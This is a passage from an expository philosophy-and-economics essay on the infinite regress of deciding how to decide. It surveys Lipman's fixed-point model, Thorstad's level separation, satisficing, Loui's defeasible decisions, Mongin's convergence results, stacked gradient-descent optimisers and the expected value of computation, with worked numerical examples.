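*Corollary.* There is a limit ordinal α such that D_α = D(S^α).

Suppose the language has two words and ξ is at most countably infinite. The sum 1 + 2 + 4 + … is then countably infinite, so the histories of any procedure are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let ω₁ be the first ordinal with uncountably many ordinals below it. Any countable sequence of ordinals smaller than ω₁ stays below some ordinal that is also smaller than ω₁. Every procedure has at most countably many instructions, each using at most countably many components, so all the levels it refers to lie below some level short of ω₁. The modeller has therefore already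 listed the procedure, and D_{ω₁} is a fixed point.

Lipman can drop the fixed limit ξ and require only that the components a computation uses form a set. There is then usually no ordinal at which the sequence stops growing. He still gets a fixed point by taking all the ordinals together, but the resulting list of options may be too large to be a set.

### A comparison with beliefs about beliefs

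Game theorists face a similar hierarchy. A player who lacks information has beliefs about the facts, beliefs about the other players' beliefs about the facts, and so on. These infinite hierarchies make a model so cumbersome that, according to *Finitely Additive Beliefs*, they kept game theorists from analysing such games for a long time. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian analysis for games with incomplete information*, modelled the hierarchies formally and showed that a player's whole series of beliefs can be summarised as a "type", which is a belief about the facts and the other players' types. Heifetz, in *The Bayesian Formulation of Incomplete Information*, later extended the construction to a much wider range of possible facts.

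Mertens and Zamir needed only a countable sequence, and Lipman explains why he generally needs more. A player's probabilities at the finite levels determine those for the whole infinite hierarchy, so no new beliefs appear at the limit, but new decision procedures do. An endless procedure can't always be treated as the limit of shorter ones that follow it for n steps and then take a payment, because the agent's opinion of the shorter procedures need not approach its opinion of the endless one. Suppose the payment stays at 100 dollars instead of shrinking, and computing costs nothing. Running n computations and then taking the payment is worth 100 dollars for every n, but computing forever is worth nothing because the agent never takes the money.

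### What the modeller still has to supply

Lipman's corollary establishes that a suitable model exists but does not show how to build it. The modeller would need to know how the agent perceives the problem, and the theory takes these perceptions as given. It has no rule for deriving them from the facts of the problem.

This is a serious gap, because an agent that does not know all the consequences of its knowledge may react differently to two equivalent descriptions. In Lipman's example, a player has 45,000 strategies, and the second on the list is always better than the first. The player will probably notice this and avoid the first. If the better strategy is in row 20,000 instead, and no other strategy is always better than the first, the player may well use the first. Ordinary game theory treats the two lists as the same game.

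In his 1999 paper, Lipman explains why a modeller cannot simply include every impossible state. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of √2 and thinks each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, the model needs at least 100,000 states where there is really only one. Standard theory requires the agent to compare every possible assignment of payoffs to states, so adding states to model limited rationality would give it far more work. Some of the states would also be very odd, since an agent that fails to see that 200 times 1 is 200 needs a state in which it is some other number. The theory also relies on what the agent would prefer if it learned various facts, and it is hard to say what anyone should prefer on learning that envelope a holds ten dollars more than b, b ten dollars more than c, and c ten dollars more than a.

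Lipman's later solution starts with the consistent states and infers the impossible ones from the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers 100 dollars to the box, it must think the box might be empty, so the modeller adds a state in which the box is empty. This gives the modeller a reason to include each impossible state, but the modeller must know some of the agent's preferences before representing the agent's perceptions.

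Without further assumptions, the 1991 model is compatible with almost any behaviour. An agent that skips the primality test may have expected it to be slow, and one that runs the test may have expected it to be fast. Lipman says that his result does not allow economists to assume optimal choice from just any list of procedures. That assumption is safe when the list is complete. Baumol and Quandt's formula for the best amount of effort covers only one level of thinking, so the corollary justifies it only if an economist can argue that the agent has no relevant options or doubts beyond that level.

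Lipman proves that a complete set of options exists, but he does not discuss another gap, which is that an infinite set need not have a best member. Suppose that n free computations followed by a choice seem to be worth 150 − 50/2ⁿ dollars. Choosing immediately seems to be worth $100, choosing after one computation $125, and choosing after two $137.50. One more computation always looks better, but computing forever pays nothing. The agent has no option that it perceives as best, even though its list may be complete. A fixed cost for each computation would solve the problem here, because the gains would eventually be too small to cover it.

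Even when there is a best option, the agent must rely on something it has not fully checked because, as Lipman observes, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. In the running example, the agent can consult the manual to learn how fast the calculator is, but not to learn how long the manual will take to find. It could ask a friend, but it might not know how long the friend will take to answer. The fixed point contains a procedure for investigating each of these doubts, but each procedure is itself open to doubt.

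### Is the model too remote from real agents?

Thorstad classifies Lipman's proposal as a "limit model" and doubts that problems this far up the hierarchy have "anything much to do with the problems that bounded agents face". A person deciding how much to save for retirement does not seem to be choosing among uncountably many levels of procedures.

Lipman answers that only the modeller works through the levels, and can ignore the length of that process once it is clear that a complete list exists. In 1999 he gives a more general reply to the complaint that such models make the agent solve a harder problem than the one it started with. If the model is "simply our representation of whatever it is the agent in fact manages to do", he argues, it makes no sense to ask how the agent performs the complex task. Similarly, a physicist can use calculus to describe the path of a thrown ball without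 supposing that the ball's motion involves any calculation.

This is a good reply to the complaint about the length of the sequence, particularly since a physical agent may never need the transfinite part. But the list of procedures is also very long. Suppose an agent can take either of two payments and can run either of two tests, each with two possible results. With at most one test, there are 2 + 2 × 2² = 10 procedures. With at most two there are 2 + 2 × 10² = 202, with at most three there are 81,610, and with at most four there are more than 13 billion. Many of these are silly because they run the same test again and again, but Lipman's model still gives the agent an opinion of every one, which is more opinions than any real agent has formed about a bet.

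An economist can accept this as a convenient fiction, like assigning someone a utility for every possible basket of groceries. But the agent cannot use the model to decide. Someone deciding whether to test the number or take the money has no list to consult, and would learn from Lipman's model only that they should do what seems best to them.

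## When it is rational to stop and act

Lin asks what would make it rational for an agent to stop deliberating, rather than what causes it to stop, which may be habit or tiredness. A good answer should also meet Thorstad's three conditions. It should specify the decision problem the agent faces, show that the problem typically has a rational solution, and show that a bounded agent could face it. Thorstad rejects two common strategies for meeting these conditions and proposes his own.

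### Judging an action by the thinking behind it

Many theorists of bounded rationality hold that an action is rational if it results from rational deliberation. Thorstad calls this strategy indirection and attributes it to Simon, who in 1976 defined procedurally rational behaviour as the outcome of appropriate deliberation. On this view, a traveller who misses an excellent hotel room because it is six miles from her conference was still rational to book the room she found, if checking rooms against a few criteria was a sensible way to search.

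Defenders of indirection try to stop the regress by applying indirection at higher levels too. On their view, deliberation is rational if rational metacognition led to it, and the same test applies to that metacognition, and so on up to some level where the regress ends. That level might be Lipman's fixed point, or a level beyond which further levels lead to the same action, as in Mongin's convergence results.

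Thorstad's main objection uses a puzzle that the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many intelligent people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People seem to go wrong by treating "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00", which turns the puzzle into an easy subtraction.

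People apparently notice the risk of error in such puzzles, so this mistake is hard to blame on poor metacognition. They take longer over them than over similar puzzles without a tempting wrong answer, and they report feeling less sure that they are right. Thorstad also argues that accepting the quick answer need not be a failure of control, because checking every quick answer would be wasteful.

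Suppose someone has to answer 100 questions, and each quick answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. Checking an answer takes effort worth 1 cent, and a wrong answer costs 10 cents. Checking everything costs 100 cents, while checking nothing costs 5 × 10 = 50 cents on average. If the person cannot tell which answers are doubtful, it is better to check none and accept about five mistakes. Someone who can roughly tell which answers are doubtful could do better by checking only those that seem more than 10% likely to be wrong, but would still miss a few mistakes.

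So a person who answers 10 cents may have managed their effort well, yet they reasoned badly about the price and formed an irrational belief. A small bet on that answer would be irrational too. Thorstad argues that a defender of indirection cannot say this, because on their view rational metacognition would make the reasoning, the belief and the bet all rational.

The experiments he cites are better evidence that people notice the risk than that they respond to it in the best way. An answer to the puzzle takes only a few seconds to check, so perhaps most people who get it wrong should have checked. But his objection requires only one case in which good control lets bad reasoning through, and someone who sensibly leaves a hundred answers unchecked will probably have reasoned badly about at least one of them.

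A defender could reply that inheritance is limited to a single step. An action would inherit its rationality from the deliberation behind it, but that deliberation would have to be good in its own right. The 10-cent answer would then be irrational because the subtraction that produced it was careless. This reply handles the puzzle but gives up the extension to higher levels that was supposed to stop the regress.

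Even a single step of inheritance causes trouble when an agent thinks for too long. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a paper on how theories of inquiry relate to bounded rationality, describes Gertrude, a security manager who has seventeen hours of video of a suspected shoplifter. The first hour gives her extremely convincing evidence, but she watches the other sixteen before concluding that the suspect is guilty. She should have stopped much earlier, yet her belief is still reasonable. Similarly, if an agent foolishly spends 300 dollars on checking whether the 500-digit number is prime, taking the better payment afterwards is still rational.

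### Settling for good enough

Another strategy is to require less of a rational agent. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act can be right if it is good enough, even when a better one is available. This makes satisficing a standard for judging the result, rather than only a way of searching. In Thorstad's example, a shopper faces a shelf of artisanal vinegars. If only the best choice is rational, the shopper must either spend half an hour comparing bottles or run a serious risk of choosing wrongly. On Slote's view, the shopper can rationally choose any bottle that is good enough.

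Jon Elster applied this idea to the regress in 1983. He claimed that at some level the agent should decide by satisficing to stop deliberating and act, and that doing so is fully rational.

Thorstad thinks Slote's standard permits too much. Slote imagined a person who sells her house for a satisfactory price although she could get more without any delay or added uncertainty. Thorstad suspects this seems reasonable only because it is hard to imagine a higher price with no drawbacks. If there were none, she could take the extra money and give it to charity. He also points out that people who learn they booked the wrong room or borrowed too much often want to change their decision, and do not usually insist that it was good enough.

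Another of Thorstad's arguments is less convincing. In it, a mother is so busy with work, food and her children's education that she pays little attention to long-term debt. She takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. Thorstad says that her family can blame her, and infers that she acted irrationally, even though she divided her attention rationally. But someone who thinks she did as well as she could with her limited attention may not blame her.

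On the regress, Thorstad objects to Elster that nothing guarantees that an agent who acts without deliberating will do well enough. Satisficing does not help either, because choosing the standard, or aspiration level, is itself a higher-order decision, like the house seller's choice of an acceptance price. Thorstad adds that the agent must also settle what order to examine the options in and how to adjust the standard as it learns more, and people often deliberate about these too.

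Elster's defenders could say that habit sets the standard, so the agent doesn't have to choose one. That explains how the agent stops. To explain why stopping is rational, they could add that the habit, too, only has to be good enough. But the agent may not know whether it is, and checking would require the further deliberation that Elster wanted to avoid.

In *Ties*, Weatherson (2024) defends satisficing in a broader sense, as any way of searching that takes account of the resources the search uses. In his example, a man called David is buying groceries. He takes the nearest can of chickpeas unless it is leaking or badly dented, checks the date on the milk, and opens the egg carton to look for cracks. Some of his friends also turn the carton over, but the one time David tried this, the eggs ended up on the floor. Weatherson argues that it is worth giving up some expected utility in the outcome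 to use a less demanding way of deciding.

Thorstad could agree with all of David's habits. He and Weatherson disagree about whether to call the choice rational when a low-effort method leads David to a can with slightly lower expected utility than another on the shelf. Weatherson thinks the choice can still be rational. Thorstad thinks it is irrational to choose anything less than the best available option, so he calls only the method rational.

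### A separate judgement for each level

Thorstad proposes judging the action, the deliberation and the metacognition independently, which he calls level separation. Booking a room is rational if no other room has a higher expected utility, and searching by satisficing is rational if no other way of deliberating does. The time and effort of thinking count when comparing ways of searching but not when comparing rooms, so a rational search can end in an irrational booking. On this view, someone who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong may have managed their effort well but reasoned badly.

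An agent then faces several decision problems rather than one that includes all the others. Thorstad says that an agent faces a problem only if it has options there as a rational agent. Most people probably face problems only at the first few levels, because they cannot respond to considerations any higher up or can do so only through processes too automatic to count as their own choices. Each problem can have its own rational solution, which may be to do nothing. Deliberating at the twelfth level, for instance, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting.

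Thorstad argues that bounded agents could face these problems without representing them in any complicated way. According to an increasingly popular account of metacognition, people largely manage their thinking by responding to feelings that arise as they think, such as a feeling that an answer is wrong. Someone who feels uneasy about the answer "10 cents" can check it without first forming a theory of their own reliability. Perhaps some animals do something similar.

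Smith (1991) asked in the subtitle of *Deciding How to Decide* whether there is a regress problem. On Thorstad's view, there can be many levels without a regress, because an action does not need approval from a higher level to be rational. He even allows that an agent might face infinitely many decision problems. An intelligence able to reason about any level would come close to this, since it would have options at each level it could reach. But it would not have to work through them all, because at nearly every level the rational option would be not to deliberate, and it could take that option by never raising the question.

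### Can the standard guide an agent?

This answer to the regress is tidy but less useful to someone wondering whether to stop. A person who knows that the best way of deliberating is rational still has to find out which way is best. Thorstad accepts that explicitly calculating expected utilities is often a poor way to maximise them. He presents maximisation as a standard of correctness, which a habit or rule of thumb may meet without any calculation.

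Philosophers make a similar distinction about belief. According to one theory, a belief is justified if generally reliable mental processes produced it. *The Internalist Conception of Justification* describes this kind of theory as suitable for specifying which beliefs are justified, but not for deciding what to believe. A person may not know which processes produced a belief, or whether they are reliable. Thorstad's standard has the same limitation when an agent does not know how its ways of deliberating compare.

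The philosopher Z Quanbeck raises a related difficulty in Syndicate's online symposium on Thorstad's 2024 book *Inquiry Under Bounds*. Theorists of bounded rationality can show that a rule of thumb gives fairly accurate answers for little effort, but Thorstad's standard requires the agent's way of inquiring to be the best available once everything of value is counted. Quanbeck thinks people's inquiries rarely meet this standard. For example, reading celebrity gossip would fail it if the reader could spend the time finding out how to do more good.

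Thorstad replies that every theory that requires the best option makes it hard to tell what is permitted. He adds that good options are often easier to find than the best one, and that rationality could be treated as a matter of degree, so that an agent that found a good way of deliberating would be fairly rational. This is a sensible concession to bounded agents, but it brings his position closer to Slote's. The remaining difference is that Thorstad can still say the agent would have been more rational if it had done better.

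In Syndicate's symposium, Jeremy Shipley considers a different difficulty that arises from applying a maximising standard separately to actions and to principles. A magistrate may be unable to follow the best general principle of justice and also perform the best act in a particular case. Shipley asks whether this tension is "a feature or a bug", and suggests that the answer depends on whether a moral theory should resolve dilemmas or merely reveal them. The traveller looking for a hotel has the same problem. She has a rational option in each of her decision problems, but searching rationally may not lead her to book the rational room. Thorstad thinks it unnecessary to find a solution to all the levels at once, though a person asking what to do might reasonably want one.

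The bet on the 500-digit number shows the conflict more clearly. Suppose the payment shrinks by a dollar a minute and the calculator's manual takes 30 minutes to find, so the agent does best to choose at once. It takes the sure 100 dollars, and the number turns out not to be prime, so the other option would have paid 200. By the agent's probabilities, the two options were equally good. But on Thorstad's later view, an agent's reasons depend on its total evidence, not on its beliefs, and the evidence here includes the digits. If evidence supports everything that follows from it, as in standard probability theory, taking the 100 dollars was irrational.

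That is a harsh judgement on an agent that had no practical way to know better. Thorstad cannot soften it by pointing out how hard the calculation is, because he counts the effort of thinking only at the higher levels. If he said that the agent's evidence does not support a conclusion it has no practical way to reach, he would have to explain why the bat-and-ball answer is irrational, since that mistake also concerns what follows from known facts. The obvious difference is that the bat-and-ball calculation is much easier.

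A wider issue is whether the reasons to stop must be available to the agent. Internalists about rationality hold that what makes a choice rational must lie within the agent's own perspective, such as its beliefs and desires. Externalists allow it to depend on other facts, such as how well a habit works in the agent's surroundings. Lin's paper discusses both views, along with the time and effort deliberation takes. He proposes a solution to the regress, which he says suggests a new way of looking at both standard Bayesian theory, which judges an agent by whether its beliefs and preferences fit together, and the theory of adaptive rationality, which judges a simple rule by how well it suits the environment where the agent uses it.

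A strict internalist may find it hard to stop deliberating. If an agent needs a reason for trusting its habit, it may also need a reason for trusting that reason. Philosophers face the same regress when they ask what justifies a belief. Foundationalists think it ends with beliefs that need no further support, coherentists think that beliefs can support one another, and infinitists accept an endless chain but deny that anyone has to recite it. An externalist can stop much sooner. If taking the sure money at once works well in bets like this one, the agent may be rational to do it without any view about why. The drawback is that an agent with a bad habit could feel just as confident and see no reason to keep thinking.

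### Acting on the best argument so far

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, starts from the position of an agent in the middle of deliberation. He treats each analysis of a decision as a defeasible argument for an action, meaning that a better argument can overturn it, typically one that takes more into account. The agent begins with a simple analysis and improves it for as long as it can.

Loui's example is a traveller deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car. The economy car is worth 2 units of utility. There is a 0.4 chance that the traveller's university department will pay for the Alfa, which would then be worth 10 units. If the department refuses, the Alfa is worth −1. Its expected utility is therefore

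0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4,

which is an argument for renting it. Then the traveller remembers that the head of department will be annoyed. This lowers the two values to 8 and −4, and the expected utility becomes

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8.

The new argument includes everything in the old one and adds the head's reaction, so it defeats the old one. The traveller should therefore now rent the economy car.

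Savage hoped that a sound small model would already reflect everything it left out, so that adding the missing details could not change the choice. Loui thinks such changes are unavoidable. He imagines calling the decision theorist Howard Raiffa from the airport for advice. Raiffa asks for every relevant distinction and then, when the caller protests that there is no time, for only the important ones. When the caller asks how important they have to be, Raiffa could propose a model of the expected utility of leaving things out, but Loui would prefer him to suggest starting with whatever comes to mind and refining it later.

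Hamlet's problem, the difficulty of knowing when one has thought enough, leads to the same regress. Loui avoids it by accepting that the highest level will be less than optimal, writing that "at some level, one has to take one's chances." He also questions whether "optimal" means much when an agent can always extend its analysis. The agent may reason about its own reasoning when that is useful, but it does not have to.

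This suits a bounded agent better than a demand for the best procedure at every level. Loui accepts that some ways of taking one's chances are worse than others, because they make an agent act too early or delay hopelessly. He leaves telling them apart to a computation done beforehand, "off-line". The traveller then doesn't have to do it at the rental desk, but whoever does the computation also has to decide when to stop.

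Loui's account works best when something outside the agent ends the deliberation. The agent then does whatever its best argument so far supports. In the bet with the shrinking payment, however, the agent can choose when to stop. Loui allows it to argue for stopping, for instance that acting now is worth 15 units and improving the model only 10. But he sees that this could bring back Hamlet's problem, because the agent could then ask whether to look for a counterargument. He mostly sets such arguments aside and assumes that time runs out.

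The decision can then depend on the order in which considerations come to mind. A traveller rents the Alfa if he runs out of time before thinking of the head of department, but with a few more seconds he rents the economy car. With more time still, he might consider whether he could fool the accounting secretary, another contingency on Loui's list, and change his mind again.

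## Whether higher levels eventually stop changing the choice

A traveller who keeps thinking of new considerations at the rental desk might hope that the choice of car will eventually stop changing. An agent's choice might also stop changing at higher levels of deciding how to decide. If every level beyond some point leads to the same action, both the agent and an economist who models the agent can ignore those levels.

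Two levels in a row can agree on a choice that the next level overturns. Take the bet that loses a dollar a minute, and suppose the primality test takes either 10 minutes or 96, with equal probability. If the agent considers only the two sums of money, it can expect 100 dollars by taking one at once. Adding the test to its options doesn't change the choice, because testing takes 53 minutes on average and is worth only 97 dollars. But if the third description adds the option of looking up the calculator's speed first, and that takes 4 minutes, this option is worth 116 dollars, as before, and the agent should choose it over taking a sum at once.

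Even if the agent learned instantly whether the number was prime, it would average only 150 dollars, so all the higher levels together can add at most 34 dollars to the 116. This limit doesn't show whether the agent's choice will change again.

### A firm that pays its programmers

Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed the regress in an abstract model in 1988, and Mongin adapted the model to a simple firm in 2000. He treats the regress as a sequence and calls it harmless if, from some level on, the agent's principle always recommends the same decision. Lipman needed a transfinite sequence for a different question, whether the list of options stops growing. The list may keep growing long after the best choice has stopped changing.

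Mongin's firm uses only labour and must choose a rule for how much to produce at each possible wage. At the first level, it looks for the most profitable rule, ignoring the cost of finding it. But programmers have to do the calculation, and the firm pays them the same wage as its other workers. At the second level, the firm subtracts their pay from its profit, which may change the best rule. Finding this second rule also takes programming, whose cost the firm counts only at the third level, and so on, as in Conlisk's series of problems.

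Mongin then assumes that a rule with a larger number of distinct decisions costs more to implement. Under this assumption, the regress converges only if the best rule at the first level is constant, meaning that the firm should produce the same amount at every wage. This condition is very restrictive, since most firms would want to produce less when labour is expensive.

Suppose a large output earns 100 and a small one 80 when the wage is low, while the large output earns 20 and the small one 50 when the wage is high. The best first-level rule is to produce the large output at the low wage and the small output at the high wage. But if a rule costs 5 for each distinct decision in it, this rule earns 100 − 10 = 90 at the low wage, while "always produce the large output" earns 100 − 5 = 95. At the high wage, the rule earns 50 − 10 = 40, while "always produce the small output" earns 50 − 5 =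 45. The second-level solution therefore assigns one constant rule to the low wage and another to the high wage. This assignment also contains two distinct decisions, so a simpler one beats it at the third level in the same way, and the same happens at every level after that.

The firm's output, however, is the same at every level. It produces the large amount when the wage is low and the small amount when it is high, and only the rule behind the output changes. The saving is also somewhat illusory. To choose the right constant rule, the firm has to know the wage and which output suits it, which is exactly what the original rule specified. The constant rule looks easier to use because the work of selecting it is done one level up.

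The output itself can change if some decisions take more resources to reach than others. Suppose the large output is worth 100 and the small one 92, and that each new level reveals a deduction from the value of whichever option is ahead. The second level takes 12 from the large output, so the small one leads by 92 to 88. The third takes 6 from the small output, so the large one leads by 88 to 86. The fourth takes 3 from the large output, and each later deduction is half the one before. The lead changes at every level forever, but the gap shrinks from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and so on, and both values approach 84.

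The gap between two options must also shrink towards zero whenever they keep changing places and the total cost of each, over all levels, is finite. The finite totals make the gap settle towards some value, and it cannot keep changing sign unless that value is zero. Mongin mentions that a regress might converge in this looser sense, and that the answer might depend on whether one looks at decisions or at their utilities, but he finds this definition less plausible than exact agreement. It may still be nearly as useful for a bounded agent, because two options that are almost equally good are hardly worth telling apart. The argument covers only options that were there from the start, so it does not apply to the manual in the bet, which was a new option worth 16 dollars more than the old ones.

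Mongin warns that the regress would be quite different if the wage did not affect the costs at every level, as it does in his model. A higher level might replace the method as well as the answer. A firm that counts the cost of optimising might switch to satisficing, and a still higher level might replace satisficing.

Mongin uses a routine to answer the objection that the regress is a problem for every decision principle and so gives no reason to reject optimisation in particular. The routine optimises up to some level and, at every level above that, accepts whatever the level below recommended, so its recommendations stop changing. He admits that it may be grossly inefficient. An agent can always make its levels agree by refusing to reconsider, so agreement is only reassuring if the higher levels could have led to a different choice.

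The agent would also need a way to find out whether higher levels stop changing the choice. Thorstad thinks convergence theorems are as remote from real agents as Lipman's model. A theorem could still help if it let the agent predict where the changes would end without going through the levels one by one.

### Doubt about the right decision rule

Mongin's firm never doubts that it should maximise profit after costs, but someone else might doubt the principle they decide by. The philosopher Lara Buchak has argued, against expected utility theory, that a rational agent may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. A person unsure whether Buchak is right needs a method for choosing despite that doubt, and may also be unsure which method to use. This regress arises even for an agent with unlimited powers of calculation.

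Suppose one rule rates an act 0 and another rates it 10. At each higher order there are two views about how to combine the pair of ratings from the order below. One view gives the first rating a weight of 0.4 and the second a weight of 0.6, while the other gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The new ratings are

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.

The same two views, applied to 6 and 3, give 4.2 and 5.1. The next pair is 4.74 and 4.47. If a and b are the ratings at one order and a′ and b′ are those at the next, then

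a′ − b′ = (0.4a + 0.6b) − (0.7a + 0.3b) = −0.3(a − b).

The views therefore swap places each time, and the gap between them shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size. The agent can also find the limit directly, because 7a + 6b is the same at every order. At the start it equals 7 × 0 + 6 × 10 = 60. At the limit both ratings equal the same value L, so 13L = 60 and L is 60/13, or about 4.62.

More generally, ratings on a common scale converge for any finite set of acts if four conditions hold:

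1. The agent takes only finitely many rules seriously, and each of them can rate every act, whatever the ratings at the order below.
2. The rules are continuous, so that a small change in the ratings below makes only a small change in the ratings above.
3. The agent has the same rules in mind at every order, with the same probabilities.
4. When the ratings of an act differ, its final rating must lie strictly between the lowest and the highest, and the agent gives no probability to any rule that denies this.

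The ratings converge mainly because of the fourth condition, which raises the lowest rating and lowers the highest at each order. The second and third conditions ensure that the two do not settle at different values.

An agent can use this to decide when to stop. Suppose the act has one alternative, which every rule rates at 5. The act's first three pairs of ratings (0 and 10, 6 and 3, 4.2 and 5.1) each have one rating above 5 and one below. In the fourth pair, 4.74 and 4.47, both are below 5. All later ratings must lie between those two, so the agent can choose the alternative and ignore every higher order. If the alternative is worth 4.6, the agent must continue to the sixth pair, about 4.63 and 4.602, before both ratings are on the same side. If it is worth exactly 60/13, the two ratings are on opposite sides of it at every finite order. The agent could compare them forever, or solve the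 equation and see that the acts are equally good.

The process can fail even when every view compromises. Suppose two views start with ratings of 0 and 10 and move towards each other by equal amounts that get smaller at each order. The gap shrinks to 3/4 of its size, then to 8/9 of what remains, then to 15/16 of that, and so on, so it falls from 10 to 7.5, 6.67 and 6.25, and approaches 5. The ratings therefore approach 2.5 and 7.5, and the agent never learns whether to prefer an alternative worth 5. This breaks the third condition, because the weights change from one order to the next. Continuing the orders past infinity can restore convergence, because a further view can compromise between 2.5 and 7.5, but a bounded agent can't work through infinitely many orders.

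The problem is worse when some views always adopt an extreme rating. If one always adopts the lowest rating and the other always adopts the highest, the ratings stay at 0 and 10. If only the pessimistic view is this rigid, the ratings converge, but not to a sensible value. Suppose the agent is 99% confident in a view that averages the ratings according to their probabilities, and gives the remaining 1% to one that always takes the lowest. Starting from 10 and 0, the averaging view gives 9.9, then 9.801, and about 3.66 after 100 rounds. The limit is 0. An agent that used this limit as its rating would choose an act worth a hundredth of a point over one it was nearly certain was worth 10.

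An agent probably cannot rule out stubborn views completely. Someone who takes the worst case seriously when choosing an act may also take it seriously when choosing a rule. The convergence result requires the agent to be certain only of what the acceptable decision rules have in common, not of which rule is right. This is a weaker assumption, but the agent still has not examined it.

### Levels that evidence hardly reaches

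Statisticians also build models in levels. A pupil's reading ability may vary around the average for the school, which varies around the average for the district, which varies around a figure the statistician assumes in advance. Prem Goel and Morris DeGroot showed in 1981 that, in models like this, data provide less information about parameters at higher levels. This does not by itself mean that the higher levels matter less.

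Suppose each of these three steps adds a variance of 1, a test score adds measurement error with a variance of 1, and all the variation follows a normal distribution. The variances of the pupil's ability, the school average and the district average are then 3, 2 and 1, and the variance of the score is 4. Seeing one score removes three quarters of the variance in the statistician's beliefs about the pupil, half of it for the school and a quarter for the district. If m is the figure the statistician assumed at the top and x is the score, the best estimate of the pupil's ability is

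¼m + ¾x.

If the test is much less accurate, with an error variance of 97, the score removes only 1% of the variance for the district average, much less than before. But the best estimate of the pupil's ability is now 0.97m + 0.03x, so if the statistician had assumed a value of m 10 points higher, the estimate would rise by 9.7 points. The top of the hierarchy almost entirely determines the estimate because the score is too noisy to correct it.

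Berger and Strawderman (1996), in *Choice of Hierarchical Priors*, studied the probabilities that statisticians assign in advance to the top-level parameters of models for estimating several averages at once. They accept that these probabilities usually affect the answers less than other parts of the model do, but the effect can be substantial, especially when there are few averages to estimate for each top-level parameter. Statisticians often treat every possible value of the top-level variance as equally plausible. Berger and Strawderman found that this typically leads to an inadmissible estimator, meaning that some other estimator has an average error at least as low whatever the true averages are, and lower for some possible values of them. They recommend giving less weight to large variances.

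An agent deciding how to decide can often check whether an answer was right, but it seldom finds out whether it should have chosen its method differently. Its highest-level habits may therefore go uncorrected for years, even though they affect every decision below them.

### Optimisers that tune optimisers

Machine learning engineers face this problem in practice. They usually train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights in the direction that most reduces its error. The engineers have to choose the size of each step. If the steps are too small, training makes little progress, and if they are too large, the weights never settle. An engineer can use another program to choose the step size, but that program usually has its own settings to choose.

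Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, used gradient descent for these settings too. Let w be the weights, f the error and α the step size. Each training step first adjusts α and then uses the new value to adjust w:

α_new = α − κ · ∂f/∂α

w_new = w − α_new · ∂f/∂w

The number κ sets how fast α can change. For plain gradient descent, ∂f/∂α is minus the product of the last two gradients (the dot product, if there are many weights). Suppose there is one weight, α is 0.10 and κ is 0.01. If the last two gradients were 2 and 3, the weight is still moving in the same direction, and α rises to 0.16. If they were −2 and 3, the last step probably went too far, and α falls to 0.04.

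A third optimiser can adjust κ in the same way, a fourth can adjust the third, and so on. Other researchers had suggested such a stack, but working out the derivatives by hand is laborious and requires knowing in advance which optimisers it contains. Chandra and colleagues used the software that calculates the network's gradients to calculate these derivatives too, so the same short piece of code can work at every level.

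In one test by Chandra and colleagues, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 produced a network with 77.48% accuracy. Adding one optimiser to tune the step size raised this to 88.35%. Training again with the step size fixed at 0.145, the value the tuner had reached, gave 88.81%. The recorded time was 16 milliseconds in all three cases. Tuning the settings of Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, raised accuracy from 91.09% to 92.74% and the time from 38 to 43 milliseconds. They also report that taller stacks of optimisers are significantly less sensitive to the setting a person chooses at the top, and that stacks of many levels remain practical.

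The likely reason is that training keeps supplying evidence about the lower settings. A poor initial step size does little lasting harm if hundreds of later steps can correct it, and the top setting mainly affects how quickly that happens. In the inaccurate reading test, by contrast, the evidence was too weak to correct the assumption at the top. The success of these stacks is therefore some reason to expect higher levels to matter less when feedback is plentiful, but little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

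Even a tall stack leaves many decisions to its programmer. For example, two of Adam's settings must stay between 0 and 1, but the tuner has no information about this limit, so Chandra and colleagues had to add code to enforce it. Every optimiser in the stack also reduces the same error. None of them can compare gradient descent with a different way of learning, as some systems that modify their own learning rule can, or check whether the network has trained for long enough.

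## Calculating whether more thought is worth its cost

When an optimiser only reduces a network's error, engineers have to work out when more training is no longer worth the electricity. To do this, they need to measure the benefit and cost of further computation on the same scale. Metareasoning is reasoning about which reasoning to do and when to stop. Artificial intelligence researchers have spent decades trying to turn it into a calculation that an agent can carry out in practice.

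### The price of a computation

In 1952, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two types of rationality. An agent with "type I" rationality follows the axioms of decision theory no matter how many resources the calculations use, while an agent with "type II" rationality takes the resources used by its own reasoning into account. In 1968, Good applied decision theory to the control of programs that search for moves in games. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), who give this history in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, developed the idea for urgent medical decisions.

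In their example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a computer has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, delay could lead to cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a high risk of dying of something like pneumonia. The computer can estimate the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts. The estimate improves the longer the computer runs, but the patient may be getting worse in the meantime.

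Suppose treatment is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above 0.4, and a few milliseconds of computing are enough to establish that the full calculation would put it between 0.6 and 0.8. More computing would make the figure more precise but could not change the recommendation, so it is worth nothing. If the range were 0.3 to 0.8, it might be worth continuing for a while, depending on how quickly delay harms the patient.

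Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of computation as the expected improvement in utility from computing for a given time. When the cost of delay can simply be subtracted from the value of the decision, this is

(expected utility of acting after the computation − expected utility of acting now) − cost of the computation.

They also define the value of perfect computation, which is what the agent would gain by getting the final answer instantly. In the 500-digit bet, this is $150 − $100 = $50, so no test of the number can be worth more than $50.

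### Beliefs as states, computations as actions

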